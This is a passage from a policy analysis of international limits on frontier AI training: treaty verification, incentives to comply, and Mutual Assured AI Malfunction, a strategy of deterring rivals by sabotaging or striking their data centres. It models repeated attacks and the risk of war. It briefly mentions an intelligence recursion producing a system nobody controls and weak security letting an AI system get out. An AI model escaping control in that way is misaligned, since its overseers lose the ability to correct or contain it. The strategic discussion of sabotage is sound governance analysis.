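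With only 1,000 hidden chips, the times rise to 6.2 and 12.7 years. The proposed decade therefore looks achievable if almost nothing is hidden and progress in training methods slows a great deal. Progress might slow, since researchers would have few training chips left for experiments. But inference-only chips would still run models that can help with research, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns. Holliday is right that AI systems could not improve themselves by training successors on these chips, but the models could still devise better training methods for someone with a hidden site.

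### Why a state would stay in

Monitoring can show whether a country is keeping to the limit, but it doesn't give the country a reason to keep accepting the limit, and better hardware doesn't change that. For example, the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were confirming that Iran was complying.

The Berkeley authors reply in Mint that governments are playing a repeated game. A state that cheats may gain something at once, but it loses the future benefits if the agreement then collapses. Let G be the gain from cheating successfully, V the future value of the agreement to the state, and p the chance that others catch the violation in time to stop it. Cheating doesn't pay if

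p > G / (G + V)

Monitors need to catch only half of all violations when the gain from cheating equals the future value, but 90% when the gain is nine times as large. On this account, better monitoring helps keep a state in the agreement because it lowers the expected reward for cheating.

Nobody can measure G, and governments will disagree about it. Leaders who think superintelligence would give them lasting dominance will put G so high that almost no monitoring is good enough. If they think it would escape their control, they will put G below zero and keep to the limit with hardly any monitoring. Fithian says the working paper considers a case in which both governments believe that pausing is in their interest, as long as they can verify that the other is pausing too. That is a reasonable starting point for a treaty, but the United States will hold at least two presidential elections over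 ten years, and a new president may not share that belief.

The formula also doesn't cover a state that leaves openly, because the monitors would have nothing to detect. The hardwired pause handles this case better than a treaty that relies on inspectors, because a country that left with only inference-only chips could not start a large training run until it had made or bought training chips. The delay might still be short, since factories running at the 2026 rate produce about 84,000 H100-equivalents a day. Once they had switched back to making training chips, they could produce enough for a run on Astra's scale in a couple of days, so most of the warning time would come from the switch itself.

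That warning would also be unequal. Fithian says China hasn't come close to bringing the whole chip supply chain within its borders, while the United States has allies that make the most advanced machines and chips. If the agreement collapsed, the American side could probably resume training sooner. The pause would preserve the American lead in models. China would give up more of its ability to recover and would need something in return, perhaps access to the approved models or control over some of the factories.

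The authors acknowledge that policymakers in both countries may lack the patience to keep cooperating. They add that unless governments regulated the companies whose models won approval, those companies could become privileged monopolists, which would give every other developer a reason to lobby against the pause. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, though he expects it could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure.

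Krueger argues that the will already exists in the United States. He points out that 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry in November 2026, and cites polls in which Americans favour a pause. The ballot results are weak evidence, because people can vote against a noisy building or a higher electricity bill without wanting to halt AI development. The polls are more relevant, but they were taken before anyone had given anything up for a pause, and they don't measure opinion in Beijing.

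The working paper doesn't claim to solve the problem of a superpower that is unwilling to pause. Fithian thinks other countries could at least slow such a state down by cutting off its chip supplies, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement.

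## Sabotage and force as the means of enforcement

If a superpower refused to pause, other countries could cut off its chip supplies, as Fithian suggests, and could also damage the data centres where it trains its models. One proposal makes the threat of sabotage the main restraint on everyone. MIRI's draft treaty relies first on inspections, sanctions and a written rule, with force held in reserve.

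### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set out the idea of deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs as follows:

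1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons fast enough to overpower its rivals, perhaps including those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals would not trust a promise that it would never do this.
3. The lead could open up quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A recursion could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even allies would have reason to object.
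4. Rivals are able to interfere. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in sites too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies are poorly protected against foreign intelligence services, and protecting them would use up time and money that they need for the race.
5. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project therefore has less reason to start one.

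The threatened responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, which risk a wider war. The milder responses are meant as warnings. MAIM's supporters want states to discuss in advance what would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance.

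MAIM doesn't cap compute. It is meant above all to deter a recursion, which a developer might start without an unusually large training run. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that better verification would let states commit to earlier red lines, and a cap in FLOP could be one of them. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can replace it with something more stable and easier to verify.

### The draft treaty's rule for using force

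Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project. These measures are mainly for countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, a deal between the United States and China would hold only until the next closest country catches up, probably within a couple of years.

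The website for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This version sets out a rule for "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

| | MAIM | Draft treaty, web version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A rival project that looks like a threat to other states' survival, above all a recursion | Credible evidence of activity aimed at superintelligence that breaks the treaty |
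| Who decides | Each state | Each member state, with a review afterwards |
| Steps before force | Espionage, warnings and minor sabotage | Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies |
| What the attacker must publish | Nothing | The purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping |
| When attacks end | No formal test | Inspectors certify that the activity has ceased, the target gives up its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed |
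| Retaliation | Possible at every step | Members promise not to retaliate |

The treaty's rule has three advantages. The target learns what it must do to make the attacks stop, whereas Iraq never learned what would end the no-fly zones. The attacker may not use the attacks to seize territory or change the target's government. A council of 15 states would review each attack and decide by majority, so neither the United States nor China could veto a judgement on its own conduct.

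But the rule restrains an attacker less than it seems to, because any member may act on its own evidence and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The text also treats any unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024, would formally meet the test for military action. Only the requirement that force be "necessary and proportionate" would protect it.

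The promise not to retaliate binds only members, but the most likely targets are countries that never joined. Under the draft, countries that have withdrawn also remain possible targets. The draft bases these provisions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one, so a country outside the treaty would probably respond to a strike as an act of aggression.

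### Would the threat be enough?

If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. In a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that it would work. They argue that a state might as well continue its project, because the worst it risks by ignoring the threat is losing the project, which it would give up anyway by obeying.

The condition for cheating in the previous section makes this objection precise. Let G be the gain from finishing the project, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and L whatever the attack costs the state beyond the project itself. Racing doesn't pay if

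p > G / (G + L)

When L is zero, the right-hand side is 1, so even a 99% chance of sabotage is not enough. When L equals G, any chance above 50% is enough. Rivals therefore have to threaten more than the project to deter a determined state, and much of that extra threat is the danger of war. This is a problem for MAIM, because the measures that make sabotage safer, such as remote data centres and limited cyberattacks, also reduce L.

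Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. The state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose slower, less alarming methods, and a refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is a weaker defence of using MAIM to enforce a compute limit, which has to stop a forbidden run altogether.

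A LessWrong post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no side would gain by changing only its own. Whether the objection holds depends on what states can see. If both sides must choose without seeing what the other does, an attack is pointless when the rival holds back, but the rival does better to race when no attack is coming. Racing then makes an attack worthwhile, which makes holding back the better choice again. This cycle settles only if both sides act partly at random, so some states that complied would be attacked. If the attacker can see a race begin and still has time to stop it, restraint is stable as long as p is high enough.

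Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would see too little of their rivals' AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM calls for more transparency. Both points are fair, but the transparency they want includes inspections of data centres, so the stable version of MAIM needs many of the same arrangements as a treaty.

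Another dispute is over how quickly a recursion could reach superintelligence. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft, argues that it might take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Neither side can settle this with evidence, since no such recursion has happened.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for each step of the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to end the Chinese government or the country's standing as a great power. If so, he thinks it about 60% likely that China would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months. He then puts the chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world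 war at 60%. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds.

The result is 15% if all three of Delaney's guesses are ten points too high, and 39% if all three are ten points too low. Even 39% is a poor basis for a limit that has to hold, and it refers to a delay of at least six months. Delaney says that whether the arrangement could last for years depends crucially on verification.

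### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain by landing nearby. The strikes caused structural damage and cut off power, and some of the equipment used to put out the fires caused water damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

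Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that Amazon at first said recovery could take at least a day. On 15 September, more than six months later, the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the damage had also taken its Bahrain region effectively offline. Amazon gave no date for recovery and told its customers to leave, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

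A few drones therefore put some facilities out of use for at least six months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were there to keep out intruders and were no use against an air attack.

Customers with copies of their data elsewhere recovered much faster than the buildings did. Amazon, which has data centres in 39 regions around the world, advised customers to move their work to other regions, and AP described the disruption as localised and limited. An AI developer with several large sites could also move a training run, so its project might be delayed by only weeks even if a damaged building stayed shut for a year.

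A determined government might rebuild in less than six months. Amazon had little reason to hurry back into a war zone, but a state that believed its survival depended on AI would repair the site under guard, almost regardless of the expense. Amazon's sites were also general cloud facilities, and a cluster built for training might be easier or harder to repair.

### Why one attack leads to the next

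Suppose that an attack stops a project for d months. The owner learns from it, so each recovery takes only a fraction q of the time that the previous one took. To keep the project stopped, the attacker must strike again as soon as each recovery ends. After attack number k, the next one is due in

d × q^(k−1) months

and n attacks keep the project stopped for a total of

T = d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q) months

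If q is below 1, T stays below d / (1 − q), however many times the attacker strikes. The table assumes the first attack stops the project for six months, roughly in line with the worst damage in the Gulf.

| Length of each recovery compared with the last | Attacks needed for 12 months | Attacks needed for 24 months | Upper limit on the total stoppage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 2 | 4 | None |
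| 90% | 3 | 5 | 60 months |
| 80% | 3 | 8 | 30 months |
| 70% | 3 | Impossible | 20 months |
| 50% | Impossible | Impossible | 12 months |

At 80%, the gap between attacks shrinks from six months after the first to less than seven weeks before the eighth, so enforcement is no longer occasional. A six-month limit needs only one attack in every row, but a ten-year limit cannot be achieved unless recovery stays slow.

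The attacker also has to strike on time. Developers save copies of a partly trained model and can keep them at another site, so the days of training between attacks add up. If every attack came one day late, a six-day run (10^25 FLOP on 50,000 H100s) would finish in the sixth gap.

Whether a state recovers faster after each attack depends mostly on its supply of chips. A state that can buy or make replacements can keep spare parts, prepare other buildings and defend them better each time. At the 2026 rate, the world's factories make 50,000 H100-equivalents in less than a day. But if other countries have cut off its supply, a state cannot replace the chips it loses. Three attacks that each destroyed 30% of its chips would leave it with about a third of them, and any later training run would take about three times as long. Force would therefore work best against a country with no chip factories,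 and worst against the United States and China.

The owner can also spread the chips out. If it divides 100,000 chips among ten sites, an attacker needs ten strikes per round, or 80 for the eight rounds in the table. With a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each, the attacker needs 800 in total. Sites that small are hard to identify by satellite, so some strikes would probably hit the wrong buildings. But training would be less efficient across so many sites.

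### Watching, waiting and stopping

Between attacks, the attacker still has to know what the rival is doing, but monitoring from outside takes few people. If one analyst at a time can follow ten sites, the 270 sites with more than 10,000 chips in the earlier model require 27 posts. Staffing these around the clock takes about 136 analysts, using a rotation factor of 1.2 because they work in their own country and need cover only for leave and training. Resident inspectors at the same sites would number about 4,600. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks, so the additional cost might be small.

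Those analysts lose certainty. They might see activity at a data centre without learning its purpose, as at Iran's bombed enrichment plants, because a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a model or answering questions. Spies and hackers may learn more, but only until the target finds them. A state that relied on threats would then have to decide whether to bomb a rival on evidence that inspectors would consider incomplete.

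Keeping armed forces ready costs more than keeping analysts on watch. At the ratio Thaler and Norton found for the Air Force, keeping 50 fighters at bases near the target all year takes about 260 aircraft with their crews, almost a fifth of the force they studied. A state with long-range missiles or good cyber forces could stay ready without rotating forces abroad. But the length of the wait matters more than the bases, because leaders would have to keep the threat believable for years while nothing visibly happened, and through several elections.

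Ending the attacks may be the hardest part. Under the draft treaty, attacks end when inspectors certify that the forbidden work has stopped, but the inspectors need permission from the country that has just been bombed. Iraq kept inspectors out after Operation Desert Fox, and Iran has kept them out of its bombed plants. If inspectors are kept out, the attacker has to either strike again or declare the threat over, without proof in either case. The draft allows the attacker to declare the threat over, which at least gives it a way to end the attacks.

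In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which had been struck that June. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and started a longer war. The nuclear programme was not the only cause of that war, but the comparison now suggests that preventive attacks need to be repeated.

### From sabotage to war

It is hard to define the point at which a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, should trigger an attack. Delaney points out that this automation grows gradually, and that a government could add computing capacity in steps too small to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and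 no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The example helps them less than it appears to, because a national blackout is sudden and obvious, while researchers inside one company may disagree about how much of their work AI systems do. A compute cap with a shared register of chips would give a much clearer line, because both sides could count the chips. The cap would also have to allow for honest mistakes, such as the gap between reported and actual FLOP that Scher and Thiergart describe.

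#### Blaming the wrong country

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM does not require the target to know who attacked it, because the aim is to stop the project, not to punish anyone. But a target that doesn't know may guess wrong and retaliate against an innocent country. Russia, for example, could attack an American data centre and benefit both from the damage and from Washington blaming China.

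Accidents and crimes could also look like sabotage by a rival. Amazon first described the damage in the UAE as a local power problem and did not say who was responsible even after confirming the drone strikes. OpenAI took about a week to link the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. A similar break-in at an AI laboratory during a US-China crisis could lead to retaliation before anyone found the real cause.

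#### Reasons to strike early

A state that can sabotage its rival's project today may not be able to next year if the rival is moving its chips underground or improving its computer security, which gives the state a reason to act early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states to attack too early. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. In their view, the race itself creates these dangers, and MAIM reduces them by giving states smaller steps to take first.

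Cyberattacks and other steps short of missile strikes are options only while projects remain vulnerable to them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became resistant to such sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Among the policies that Delaney says follow from favouring MAIM is avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity at AI companies.

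Leaving data centres vulnerable to sabotage and attack would be hard to justify after 2026. Security weak enough to let a rival government in would also help thieves, and it could make it easier for an AI system to get out. Owners also have ordinary reasons to strengthen their buildings. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres after the Iranian strikes. A rival that feared a bid for dominance might see such construction as preparation for one.

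#### Attacking a nuclear power

Delaney lists possible attacks on the United States, up to the use of nuclear weapons, but considers each more severe step much less likely than the one before. He notes that rivals with nuclear weapons have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. A conventional missile strike on either country's soil would break that pattern. The side under attack might also be unable to tell, in the minutes available, whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

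Repetition makes this worse. If each attack has a chance e of starting a major war, the chance that n attacks start one is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance that a single attack leads to war, is 5%, the eight attacks needed to hold a project back for two years would carry a 34% risk of war. The figure of eight attacks assumes that each recovery takes 80% as long as the last. At 1% per attack, the total risk would still be about 8%. Nobody knows the real value of e, but it would probably be lower for a cyberattack and rise as patience ran out.

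Whether such a risk is worth taking depends on what the attack prevents. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as MIRI's researchers do, could accept a substantial risk of nuclear war to stop it, but someone who puts the danger at 1% could not. Delaney similarly argues that people who disagree about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, or how bad a nuclear war would be, will reach opposite conclusions about MAIM from the same facts.

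#### Harm to everyone else in the building

The strikes on data centres in the Gulf disrupted nearly 60 AWS services, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. Banks, hospitals, governments and transport companies depend on such data centres. An attack meant to stop one training run could therefore cut off thousands of unrelated customers.

Building AI sites far from cities, as MAIM's supporters recommend, would reduce deaths from an attack, but it wouldn't protect people who use the sites remotely. Under the draft treaty, members would avoid co-locating AI chips with other computers, apart from supporting equipment. That would help more, although the chips would still run models that hospitals and businesses use. The harm from an attack would also grow as more of the economy came to rely on those models.

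### What the critics would do instead

Wildeford argues against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Delaney have questioned whether one country could ever get far enough ahead to make sabotage worthwhile, since American and Chinese models are probably only months apart. If they are right, a government worried about its rival could catch up, perhaps by stealing the rival's models, and would not need to attack.

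Some RAND researchers would drop the threat altogether. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that rivals rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes.

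Frelinger and Mueller's approach carries less risk of starting a war, but they say it is not a way to restrict the pace of AI. It would also make American projects harder to sabotage, while MAIM depends on those projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states won't accept verification without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage could be one. That may be true of the first agreement, but once inspectors were in place, a government that still expected an attack would have good reason to hide some of its chips from them.
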